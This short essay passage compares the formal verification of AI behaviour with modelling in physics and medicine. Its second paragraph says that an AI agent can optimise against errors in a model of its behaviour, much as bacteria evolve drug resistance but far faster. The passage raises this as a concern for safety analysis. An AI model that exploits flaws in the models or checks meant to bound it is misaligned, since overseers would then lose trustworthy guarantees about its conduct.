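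Covering every case also differs in kind from sampling a few, but that difference is between proof and experiment, so it doesn't separate verification from physics. Tolerance of small errors and uniformity from place to place are matters of degree. Small errors matter less in a model of a robot's brakes than in a model of the weather, and an architecture that a manufacturer enforces may vary less than gravity does between the equator and the poles.

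An AI agent can optimise against the errors in a model of its behaviour. Astronomy doesn't have this problem, because errors in a theory don't affect how a planet moves. Medicine does, and the difference there is mostly speed. Bacteria may need months or years of exposure to a drug before a resistant strain becomes common, while an agent may be able to try 100,000 programs over a weekend.
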